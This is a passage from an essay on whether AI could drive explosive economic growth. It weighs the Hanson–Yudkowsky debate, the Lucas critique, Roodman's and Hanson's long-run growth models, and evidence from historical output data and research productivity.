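The outside view is therefore different from the precedent view. Hanson, the main advocate of the outside view in this debate, forecasts growth far above 30%. In IEEE Spectrum, he argued that most innovations, including fire, writing and computers, left the growth rate of their era roughly unchanged, while a few very rare ones led to farming and industry. If so, the weak effect of computers on growth shows only that they were an ordinary innovation. He also noted that each switch to a new growth rate took less time than the economy had previously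 needed to double. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so the next switch would be over within a few years.

His class is very small, however. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three modes, hunting, farming and industry, which gives only two jumps. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, a page from the forum LessWrong, Brian Holtz doubts that two events make a series and suspects that people call them "phase shifts" to convince themselves that some simple law is at work. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume that the present growth rate will continue either, and that any forecast of future transitions needs some model. Erdil's point is fair, but the two jumps, while they show that growth can jump, are still little evidence of how far it would jump next time.

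Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject on a blog in late 2008, in posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works when the new case is about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. He thinks this is true of this year's Christmas shopping but doubts that it is true of self-improving machines, and he takes it as a warning sign that everyone finds a different reference class obvious. He also considers the resulting forecasts too precise, since nobody should be able to say that the economy will double every one to twelve months in the next growth mode. He admits that this complaint is a little suspect, because it amounts to saying that if he doesn't know, nobody else can.

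### The Lucas critique

By the 1960s, economists had measured a fairly regular relation, called the Phillips curve, in which unemployment was lower in years of higher inflation. Many concluded that a government could keep unemployment low permanently by accepting more inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that it could not, and Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned their argument into a general warning about statistical models.

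Lucas imagined sellers who can see the price of their own goods but not the general level of prices. When a seller's price rises, it may be because customers want more of that product, which is a reason to produce more, or because all prices are rising, which is not. The seller has to guess, using the inflation that he is used to. In simplified form, this gives

output above trend (%) = s × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

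where s measures how strongly sellers respond. Suppose s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for decades. In a year when it happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above trend, and a statistician with many such years will find a stable relation. If the government now holds inflation at 4%, output rises by 1% at first. Then sellers come to expect 4%, and output returns to trend. The data were correct, but the relation held only as long as average inflation stayed the same. Even s can change, since sellers who have lived through erratic inflation will blame more of any price rise on it and respond less.

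Errors of this kind can be large. Two economists had estimated the effect of a tax credit for investment as if firms expected it to be permanent. Lucas considered a credit that was on for one year and off for five, on average. By his rough calculation, switching it on would raise the amount of equipment that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the economists had estimated, because firms would hurry to buy while it lasted. He thought a better model would lower the figure somewhat. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) summarizes the critique: policymakers can't rely on a measured relation to persist once they adopt a policy that exploits it.

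Lucas still saw a use for historical data. He praised the short-term forecasts of the models he criticized, which did well partly because forecasters kept adjusting the models for recent errors. He also expected some quantities, such as people's willingness to work more now and less later, to stay fairly stable when policy changed. Economists could measure these under one policy and use them to predict the effects of another.

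It is hard to know which quantities are stable across regimes. Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon found that Lucas's own critique applied to the method he and Thomas Sargent recommended for evaluating policies. Looking for what underlies an observed relation therefore does not guarantee finding something that will remain stable.

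### Yudkowsky's use of it

Lucas was writing about people who change their behavior when a government changes its policy. Yudkowsky applies the same form of argument to a change in who does the research. His example is a chart that Kurzweil used to present, in which Moore's law ran smoothly past the point where a $1,000 computer equals a human brain to the point where it equals a billion brains. Yudkowsky asked him whether it made sense to extend a curve produced by human researchers that far. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence would keep the curve going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them.

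Yudkowsky saw no reason why those two rates should match. In his view, chips improve because engineers solve a series of problems, not because time passes, and Moore's law measures how fast human engineers solve those problems. He imagined minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and experience the equivalent of the time from Socrates's birth to Turing's death in under 21 hours. He asked whether anyone would still expect their next generation of chips to take 18 months.

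The same reasoning applies to economic growth, because people with essentially the same brains produced all the technological progress on record. On this reading, 150 years of 2% growth measure how fast a slowly growing number of human minds can solve the problems, and economists can't infer from that how fast other minds would solve them. Yudkowsky's figure covers only thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world, so Max More's point about slow experiments and factories still stands. Yudkowsky therefore concluded only that progress should speed up, and declined to say by how much.

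### Hanson's case for tested ideas

Hanson thought it far too easy to invent new, unmeasured concepts such as "difficulty" and "optimization power". In his debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that forecasters should first test a new theory on familiar cases, where there is plenty of evidence to check it against. For unfamiliar cases, they should use ideas that have already passed such tests: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." He preferred the concepts of growth economics, which hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking against data and against each other. As a caution, he recalled the investors who said the old rules did not apply to the dot-com economy.

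Hanson also rejected the charge that he was drawing shallow analogies. He argued that every comparison ignores some features, and that which ones matter depends on the question. For example, how easily a hammer fits in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass, while texture and color affect how it would look on a wall. Yudkowsky replied that shape also matters for carrying, since a thin ten-foot pin would be hard to pack. He believed that people find out which features matter by thinking about causes, so Hanson's choice of "sudden growth speedups" as the relevant feature already relied on a causal theory that Hanson had not defended.

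I think Yudkowsky's better reply was that past data usually fit several theories equally well. Chip makers' records are compatible with a law about the passage of time, a law about rising investment, and a law about how much thinking engineers do. These laws make different predictions about what happens when the engineers run on chips, but we can't use familiar cases to decide between them if all those cases have human engineers. When Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed, Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job.

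Hanson had a good counterexample in the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and so on. His team went on to demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The mechanism was plausible and the team was brilliant, but the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Engelbart never predicted that he would take over the world, but his case shows that a feedback loop that looks strong in theory can turn out weak. Yudkowsky answered that the loop was incomplete because better tools did not improve the brains of the people using them.

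Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected growth to become much faster than today's. Hanson reached this conclusion using a standard growth model in which firms can turn computers into workers. The two disagreed mainly about whether one machine might suddenly outgrow everyone else. Hanson put the probability at less than 1% and estimated that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Hanson's demand for tested concepts therefore supports the precedent view less than it may seem to.

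### Which hypotheses the record tests

A small calculation makes the logic clearer. The numbers are illustrative. On hypothesis A, something caps growth whoever does the work. On hypothesis B, growth has a cap because human labor grows slowly. Someone who starts with even odds can update them by Bayes' rule:

new odds of B against A = old odds × (chance of the observation if B is true / chance if A is true)

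Both hypotheses predict steady growth of 2% for as long as people do the work. If the observed record had a 90% chance under each, the ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and even odds stay even. Another century of the same data would not change them. A skeptic who remembers the dot-com investors and gives B only 10% will still give it 10% after looking at the record. Disagreement about these two hypotheses therefore comes from the starting odds.

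The record does bear on bolder claims. Suppose a bolder version of B gave a 60% chance that computers alone would raise growth, while A gave it 5%. Growth did not rise, which had a 40% chance under the bolder version and a 95% chance under A. The probability of the bolder version then falls from 50% to

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) ≈ 30%.

If growth had risen, it would have gone up to about 92%. The bolder version predicted a rise, which plain B did not, and that prediction was wrong.

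How much probability the bolder version lost depends on how clear the observation is. World growth has slowed since the 1960s, and a commenter in *two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, an online discussion, attributes much of the decline to slower population growth. This decline could be hiding a boost from computers. Suppose there was an even chance that other changes would hide any boost. The chance of seeing no rise would then have been 70% under the bolder version and 97.5% under A, and the probability of the bolder version would fall only to about 42%. But the same commenter adds that growth per person has fallen in rich countries too, and slower population growth does not directly explain that.

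People who believed the bolder version also can't retreat to plain B without lowering their total confidence in B. Suppose someone gave 50% to A, 40% to plain B and 10% to the bolder version, and thought computers alone were equally unlikely to raise growth under A and plain B. After the clear observation, A rises to 53% and B's total falls to 47%. If the 50% for B had been split evenly between the two versions, B would have fallen to about 42%.

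The record can therefore show whether growth accelerates when people get better tools or faster calculations, since this has happened many times. It is evidence against the view that electricity or computers would raise growth far above 2% on their own. It can't show what happens once human work is no longer needed, because it contains no example of that. Even if B is true, growth need not reach 30%, since the next limit might stop it at 5%.

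### What the regime-change view has to rest on

People can take the Lucas critique too far. Excluding every observation from before AGI would remove the historical record as evidence against explosive growth, but it would also remove all evidence for it. The regime-change view therefore needs support from mechanisms that people can test individually in the present economy and then combine in a new way.

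Physicists have predicted a change of regime before it happened. Yudkowsky describes how Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, in Chicago in 1942. As Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in steps, the neutron level rose each time and then leveled off. A forecaster with only this record would have expected it to level off again. Fermi had calculated how many new neutrons each neutron would produce on average, and he announced before the last step that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Each neutron was producing an average of 1.0006 new ones, barely above the threshold of 1. Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands thinking machines nearly as well as Fermi understood uranium.

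Hanson's 1998 model uses the supply and demand for investment to explain both slow and fast growth. In the slow mode, people's preference for having money sooner limits investment, and in the fast mode the world's total wealth does. Economists can check how people save today, but the model could still fail if machines or their owners save very differently.

Yudkowsky notes that Intel's spending on research and factories grew exponentially, but computing power doubled in less time than the spending did. If computing power doubles every two years and research effort every four, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much effort as the last. In Yudkowsky's example of computers that take over chip research, growth runs away only if this factor stays below 2. Data from human engineers are therefore some evidence about machine engineers, if most of the effort is thinking and the factor holds. Neither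 condition is certain, because much of Intel's money went into factories, and the trend in single-processor speed broke down in 2004 while people were still doing the research.

Anyone who argues from mechanisms should also say what would refute their view. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down how much improvement it expects from a given investment in thinking, and which historical observations would prove it wrong. In the 2008 debate, he named outcomes that his own theory ruled out, including a machine that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart person and then stops, and a machine that its programmers push smoothly past human level without setting off an intelligence explosion.

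Those outcomes concern what machines can do, so the growth claim needs a separate test. If machines did essentially all research and physical production, and output per person still grew at 2% a year for decades, hypothesis B would be wrong. That test would come very late, and an earlier one is possible only if supporters of the regime-change view say in advance how much faster growth should be when machines do half or nine-tenths of the work. Otherwise they can always blame slow growth on whatever work people still do.

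## Ten thousand years of world output

Growth in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years, so that period contains no lasting change in the growth rate to study. The longer record contains two jumps in growth, one after the start of farming and one after industrialization. The likelihood of a third depends on how those two came about, but nobody was measuring world output at the time.

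### Where the numbers come from

Economists reconstruct world output by multiplying estimates of population and average income. Their population estimates start from ancient censuses, such as those of China and Rome, and from how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplies most of the figures before the year 1, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that published figures rarely differ by more than 30%. Because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers, this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if the estimates were independent.

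Nearly everyone takes historical income figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. In 1990 dollars, he estimated average world income per person at $467 a year in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, with estimates at shorter intervals after that. He has no figures for dates before the year 1, so Roodman assumes $400 in 10,000 BCE, which is Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. With a population of four million, that puts world output at $1.6 billion. The next date in Roodman's series is 5000 BCE.

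Between Maddison's dates, Roodman assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death. Since estimated income stays between about $400 and $570 until 1500, almost all the earlier changes in output come from changes in population. Anyone who fits a curve to output before 1500 is mostly fitting it to a few linked guesses about population.

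The economist Brad DeLong, whose series Hanson used, estimated early incomes differently, from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, average income was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth, and DeLong applied this relation to much earlier periods. This illustrates the problem Lucas described, since incomes were escaping subsistence in the period the relation comes from but not in the distant past. DeLong's method shows income rising between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later found a small fall. He also added a fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods.

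HYDE, a database built for climate modeling, gives error ranges for population of ±5% in 1900, ±25% in 1700, ±75% in the year 1 and ±100% in 10,000 BCE. Estimates for earlier dates are even less certain. Hanson replaced some old estimates with newer ones, including half a million people around 750,000 BCE. Roodman checked the calculation behind that figure and found that its inputs, an inhabited area and a population density, multiply to 9.65 million. The figure's author agreed that his paper probably contained a mistake.

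### Growth that rises with size

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population spanning about 2,000 years. They reasoned that people copy each other's inventions, so a larger population, which has more inventions to copy, should grow faster. Exponential growth, by contrast, requires no contact between people, because two populations that each grow at 1% a year also grow at 1% when counted together. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that suggests they were not entirely serious.

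On a curve like theirs, population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The world had about three billion people in 1960, 67 years before the end, so it should have had six billion in 1993 and twelve billion around 2010. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) recounts that the curve was more accurate than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. By 2010, population had reached only about seven billion. Families had fewer children, which ended the 2,000-year pattern within a decade of its publication. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved.

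The economist Michael Kremer (1993) explained the acceleration in economic terms and extended the population series to a million years. In his model, the food supply limits population, so better technology soon means more people at the same low income. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. If the population doubles, technology improves about twice as fast, and so population growth also roughly doubles. His estimates agreed with this. Using data up to 1960, he found that the growth rate rose with population to the power of 1.22, and another estimate gave 1.03, where 1 would mean exact proportion.

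Roodman applied the same idea to output and added chance. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate of output = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks,

where Y is world output, s measures how strongly output feeds back into growth, and δ allows for steady losses, such as forgotten knowledge. B is the same as c − 1 in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, so growth is exponential on average if B is zero and hyperbolic if it is above zero. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. An economy ten times larger therefore grows 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times faster.

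In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman shows how such a feedback might arise. His example economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. If people then invest the same share of output as before, they add four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. The economy grows fourfold in one generation and ninefold in the next, without people investing a larger share of output.

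The random shocks have lasting effects. A plague, for example, lowers output, which slows later growth. Roodman simulated thousands of alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In a sample of twenty, one economy takes off by 3000 BCE and others still have not by 5000 CE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, which is a good fit, although Roodman had calibrated the model on the same data. Starting from output in 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047. The chance that a path never does so is about 1 in 10^69, but this assumes that the equation continues to hold, which is far less certain.

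Errors in the ancient data make surprisingly little difference to this result. When Roodman cut the oldest figures by almost two-thirds, the newest by 1%, and the rest by amounts in between, the date moved only to 2050. Raising the figures by corresponding factors moved it to 2043. But this tests only for errors that all go in the same direction.

The model does much worse at predicting what came next. With data up to 1700, it gives only about a 5% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile of what the earlier data implied, and since 1990 it has been well below the middle. The model therefore underestimates the industrial revolution and overestimates growth today. A short calculation shows by how much. Without shocks or losses, output becomes infinite after

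1 / (B × current growth rate) years.

If this takes 28 years from 2019, the economy must have been growing at about 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year, roughly twice the true rate. The forecast date has also moved later. With the same series cut off in 2000, the median date was 2031, or 31 years away. In 2019, it was still 28 years away.

Other choices of data shift the date by much more. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses DeLong's series, extrapolates the trend from different periods. Output becomes infinite between 1700 and 2000 on the trend of the first five centuries CE, in about 2100 on the trend from 500 to 1000, and in the late twentieth century on the trend from 1300 to 1950. Growth has accelerated much less over the past century than these trends imply, and it has slowed over the last half-century.

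Roodman does not expect infinite output either. In one version of his model, production uses up natural resources faster than sunlight renews them, so output surges and then collapses almost to zero. He concludes that an economy in which everything feeds back into everything else is unstable and could either grow explosively or collapse.

### Growth in separate steps

Hanson's growth modes are the main alternative. He fitted 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE, mostly DeLong's, with a formula in which each mode grows at a constant rate and a faster one gradually takes over. The version of May 2000 gives these results:

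| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Doublings of output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% | more than 9.2 so far |

Hanson reports an average error of 1.7% for this model, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has at most three. With data this uncertain, some of the closer fit may come from the model matching errors in the estimates.

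The industrial doubling time is much shorter than the 15 years in which Hanson thought the economy was actually doubling. He attributed the difference to a slow changeover, in which industry would not contribute as much as farming until 2020. His formula puts growth at that point at roughly the average of the two modes' rates, a little under 6% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. Hanson's data include DeLong's allowance for better goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth and so explains only part of the gap. Like Roodman's curve, Hanson's model predicted faster growth by now than the world has had.

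Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. The three-mode model predicted that output would grow 22-fold, and it actually grew 37-fold. The model got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years, but put the changeover in 2060. A rival model that adds up four exponential modes came closer on output, predicting 35-fold growth.

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He also counted the shift from animal brains to the hunting economy, which grew about 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He called this a "remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on his choice of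 model. The four-mode model has almost the same average error, 1.8%, and puts the next doubling time between about two and a half weeks and four years.

The forecast also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, Hanson (1998) wrote that the economy might switch within about 50 years to a doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000 he preferred the three-mode model, which gave a doubling time of about two weeks. In the final version, from December 2000, he kept the pattern of each mode growing about a hundred times faster than the last, but wrote that it only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. All these versions describe the same history, so any single doubling time taken from them is very rough.

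In Hanson's account, a new growth mode starts as a tiny part of the old economy, so it affects total growth only late in its development. In his illustration, a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks raises the world's growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. The 6% rise would take an economy growing at 3% to about 3.2%, a change nobody would notice. By 2047 the world economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. If transitions happen this way, steady growth today is only weak evidence that none is coming, and growth figures would give very little warning.

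### What the early data can settle

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an informal study of premodern growth, Ben Garfinkel doubts that anyone can show a steady acceleration before the industrial revolution. He examined the claim that, until the twentieth century, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy. When he fitted population data up to 1700, the exponent relating the growth rate to size came out somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes 1, which would mean exact proportion, but includes zero, which would mean exponential growth. He did not conclude that growth was exponential, because he thought the data too poor to support any such test.

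Garfinkel also doubts that one equation could describe such different ways of life. Human evolution and changes in climate may explain much of the growth among hunter-gatherers. Farmers grew in number by clearing land and spreading better crops and animals, while industrial economies draw on fossil fuels and organized research. He thinks growth in each earlier era was most likely irregular but stayed below some rough maximum until something removed the obstacle to faster growth. The rise in population after 1500, which looks on a chart like the start of an acceleration, owed a good deal to the one-time arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

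Roodman replied that exact proportion was the wrong thing to test, because growth that rises less than in proportion to output still accelerates without limit. His own estimate of 0.55 is well short of proportion. He also objected that Garfinkel had not said what kind of errors his alternatives allowed. Without limits on the errors, every curve fits every history, so the fits can't be compared. But he agreed that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are all in the past.

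A rough calculation by Paul Christiano, who argued against Garfinkel in the same exchange, is a useful check. Suppose population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, from four million people in 10,000 BCE to some 50 billion by the year 1. Growth must therefore have been slower before the year 1 than after it. An error in the year 1 figure alone would overturn this conclusion only if the true figure were about 2.5 times higher, so that population merely doubled by 1700. Steady growth at that rate would turn four million people into about 240 million, which is close to the usual estimates. An error that large is possible but lies outside HYDE's range.

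Christiano's calculation cannot distinguish a growth rate that kept rising slowly from one that jumped once, when farming spread, and then stayed constant for thousands of years, though. If population barely grew until about 5000 BCE and then doubled every 909 years, as in Hanson's farming mode, it would have risen about fortyfold by the year 1, to roughly 160 million, and a little under fourfold from then to 1700. That also fits the estimates reasonably well.

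The best evidence that growth in income per person has accelerated doesn't depend on ancient data. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of Davidson's report, takes the argument from a 1997 article by Lant Pritchett. People below a certain income starve, and average income in the United States is now about 100 times that minimum. At 2% a year, income grows a hundredfold in about 233 years. Income therefore can't have been growing at 2% since much before 1800, or people would have started out too poor to survive. Growth in living standards was once much slower than it is now, whatever the exact shape of the curve.

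### From 0.3% to 3% to 30%

Benjamin Jones accepts that growth accelerated, but he does not accept Davidson's argument that a past rise from 0.3% to 3% makes 30% conceivable, because the ratio depends on the starting point. If growth was once 0.03% a year, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% conceivable. If growth was ever zero, the ratio is infinite. The absolute increase is about three percentage points from any of these starting points, so there is precedent for a gain of that size but not for the 27 points needed to reach 30%.

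Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he pointed out that in 1600 Jones's measure would also have counted against 3% growth, since growth had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points by then. He also suggested counting only growth rates that societies had sustained for several doublings of output, so that nobody could choose an arbitrarily low starting rate.

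Davidson's rule excludes a starting rate of zero, but it doesn't set the ratio at ten. On Hanson's estimates, the hunting economy doubled almost nine times, so its growth rate qualifies under the rule, and the next mode grew about 250 times faster. The same jump from 3% would bring growth to several hundred percent a year. The ratio can therefore support 30%, but it supports much higher rates equally well. Jones's measure, meanwhile, would have ruled out the industrial revolution. Neither Davidson nor Jones derived his scale from an account of what causes growth to rise, and without one there is little reason to trust either scale.

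Roodman's model does contain such an account, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. With B at 0.55, growth becomes ten times faster when the economy is about 66 times larger. If growth were 3% now and began to follow the model's curve, it would reach 30% after about 55 years, but growth has not been following the curve.

Jones also thinks that people underestimate what 30% annual growth would mean. He reckons that 25 years of it would make people about 1,000 times richer (the unrounded figure is 705). Since Americans today are only about 100 times above the starvation threshold, he compares this with repeating all the progress in history ten times over. Davidson replied that for most of history, progress went into feeding more people instead of raising incomes, so the comparison leaves out much of what people achieved. He preferred to say that ten years at 30% would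 bring about as much progress as the past century. Jones accepted the point, and thought a decade of such growth more plausible than a century of it, which would multiply incomes by 250 billion.

He also objected that an economy would struggle to absorb so much change. To double productivity every two and a half years, firms would have to replace most of their equipment almost as soon as they had installed it. Airlines would lose their investments and pilots' skills would lose their value, for example, so both groups would try to block whatever replaced them. Most people also live in countries that have not fully adopted existing technology. Davidson accepted that politics could delay explosive growth a good deal, but thought it would not prevent it forever. If even one region allowed machines to take over production, it would outgrow the others, which would either copy it or become a small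 part of the world economy.

Davidson also described a route that would need fewer new inventions. Average income in the world was about $10,000 a year. If AI allowed everyone to consume what people with $1 million a year already do, output per person would rise a hundredfold, and over 18 years this would amount to growth of about 30% a year. Jones answered that this is catch-up growth, which has its own obstacles, such as corruption, weak property rights and civil conflict, and that nobody had explained how AI would remove them. Davidson's point that skilled labor is scarce in poor countries is a partial answer. Skilled people who move there do earn high salaries, which suggests that more such labor would raise output even under existing institutions. (Jones's main objection is that tasks which machines can't speed up would hold back the rest, and this has to do with how an economy works,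 not with ancient history.)

### Counting by years or by doublings

If there have been two transitions to much faster growth in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BCE, one to farming and one to industry, and the chance of another is constant over time, then the probability of another in the 74 years left until 2100 is about 1.2%.

Suppose instead that the chance of a transition is the same for each doubling of output. On Roodman's figures, world output rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, or about 15.5 doublings. At 3% growth a year, it would double about 3.2 more times by 2100. Given two transitions in the past 15.5 doublings, the expected number by 2100 is 3.2 × 2/15.5, or about 0.41, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.41), or about a third.

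| What the chance depends on | Record since 10,000 BCE | Record since two million BCE |
|---|---|---|
| Years elapsed | 1.2% by 2100 | 0.007% by 2100 |
| Doublings of output | 33% by 2100 | 23% by 2100 |

The second column adds Hanson's 8.9 doublings under hunting. Both rows use the same historical facts, but their answers differ by a factor of almost thirty in one column and several thousand in the other. People who agree completely about the past may therefore disagree about whether such transitions are extremely rare or another could easily come this century.

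Hanson's work gives some reasons to measure growth eras in doublings of output rather than years. He suggests that the number of attempts to find a faster way of growing may rise with the size of the economy, so a century in a large economy could include more attempts than a millennium in a small one. His estimates also show more similarity between eras in doublings than in years. Hunting lasted about two million years and farming less than seven thousand, but output doubled 8.9 times during hunting and 7.6 times during farming. This similarity could easily be a coincidence, however, and the transition to industry is spread over such a long period that its date depends on the model.

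The one-third probability assumes that each doubling has the same chance of bringing a transition, however many have already passed, so it does not imply that another transition is due. Hanson also tried treating the number of doublings per mode as a rough schedule. If industry had lasted as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. If growth were 1.5% a year instead of 3%, there would be fewer doublings, and the one-third probability would fall to about 18%.

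Holden Karnofsky argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that whether growth accelerated smoothly or rose in separate steps, the record is enough to answer someone who treats constant growth as the normal pattern that any forecast must overcome. He is right on this point, because anyone who took the slow growth of earlier millennia for a permanent ceiling would have been wrong, and the past 150 years are a short period by comparison. But that mistake shows only that there was no ceiling at that level, and a higher one could still exist. Karnofsky also accepts that there is no strong reason to expect future growth modes to follow the pattern of past ones.

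The record also does not link a further rise in growth to AI. In Kremer's account, growth accelerated because more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The link between output and population weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI Impacts suggests that machines able to substitute for human labor might change this, since an economy could then turn extra output into extra workers again. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the long record cannot test it because people did all the inventing during the past ten thousand years.

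## Steady growth since 1870 and the fastest growth on record

The data after 1870 are far better than anything earlier, and in the United States they show hardly any acceleration in growth. Charles Jones's survey *The Facts of Economic Growth* puts American output per person at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold rise, or about 2% a year. Because growth compounds, a rate of 2.5% would have made Americans about twice as rich in 2014 as they were.

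The largest deviation from the trend is the Great Depression, when output per person fell by more than a quarter in four years. Output then recovered, rose above the trend during the Second World War, and later returned to it. In 1995 Charles Jones fitted a constant growth rate to the years from 1880 to 1929 and used it to forecast output per person in 1987. The forecast was off by only about 5%.

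Growth looks less steady from other starting dates and in other places. The blog Nintil, using Maddison's data, finds that American growth has averaged 1.95% since 1870 but 1.76% since 1800, which implies about 1.4% a year between 1800 and 1870. Growth therefore sped up before it settled. Davidson notes that the trend is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole. Growth has also been slower recently. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports that American output per hour of work grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year since. After 18 years, that difference puts output per hour about 12% below the old trend.

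World growth peaked in the quarter century after World War II. DeLong, in *The Reality of Economic Growth*, puts population growth at 1.9% a year between 1950 and 1975, higher than in any other period he lists. Total output grew by about 5% a year from 1950 to 1973, on Maddison's figures, and by a little over 6% in the best single years. The fastest annual world growth on record is therefore about a fifth of the 30% threshold.

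Most economists expect growth to continue at about its recent rate. In a survey that Davidson cites, experts forecast that world output per person would grow by an average of 2.1% a year until 2100, and all of them thought it at least 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. But the organizers had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates and had not mentioned AI, so the survey adds little to the record on which the experts based their answers.

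### Why new technologies did not raise the rate

Charles Jones bases his 2026 version of the precedent argument on the inventions behind this trend. In a passage that the Conversable Economist blog quotes, he lists Edison's experiments on electric lighting in the 1870s, then engines, airplanes, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Many of these spread through the whole economy, and many also automated part of the work of research, but apparently none changed the long-run growth rate. The research tools matter most here because they are evidence against the simplest feedback theory, in which anything that helps researchers makes growth accelerate.

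Computing is his most extreme example. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. He asks whether anyone who had foreseen this in 1970 would have predicted another half century of 2% growth.

In his slides on the same subject, Jones suggests that these inventions may be what kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the latest great idea to do so. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates, essentially all the growth in total factor productivity (the output that firms get from a given amount of labor and capital) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. This shows how automation can be essential to growth without making it accelerate, though the size of the effect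 depends on their assumption that tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

### More researchers for the same growth

If growth needs a constant supply of great inventions, the next thing to ask is what the inventions cost. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Many growth models treat research productivity as constant, so that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. To test this for the American economy, Bloom and colleagues divided spending on research, software and other creative work by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, this number rose 23-fold, while productivity growth fell by somewhat less than half. Each researcher's contribution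 to the growth rate therefore fell by a factor of 41.

The total could be misleading if researchers had simply spread out over more and more products while remaining as productive as ever on each one. So Bloom and colleagues also looked at single fields and firms. These are some of the results in their 2017 working paper:

| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve |
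|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields, research on seeds only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 |
| Corn yields, wider measure of research | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 |
| Cotton yields, wider measure of research | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | none |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −5.7% | 12 |
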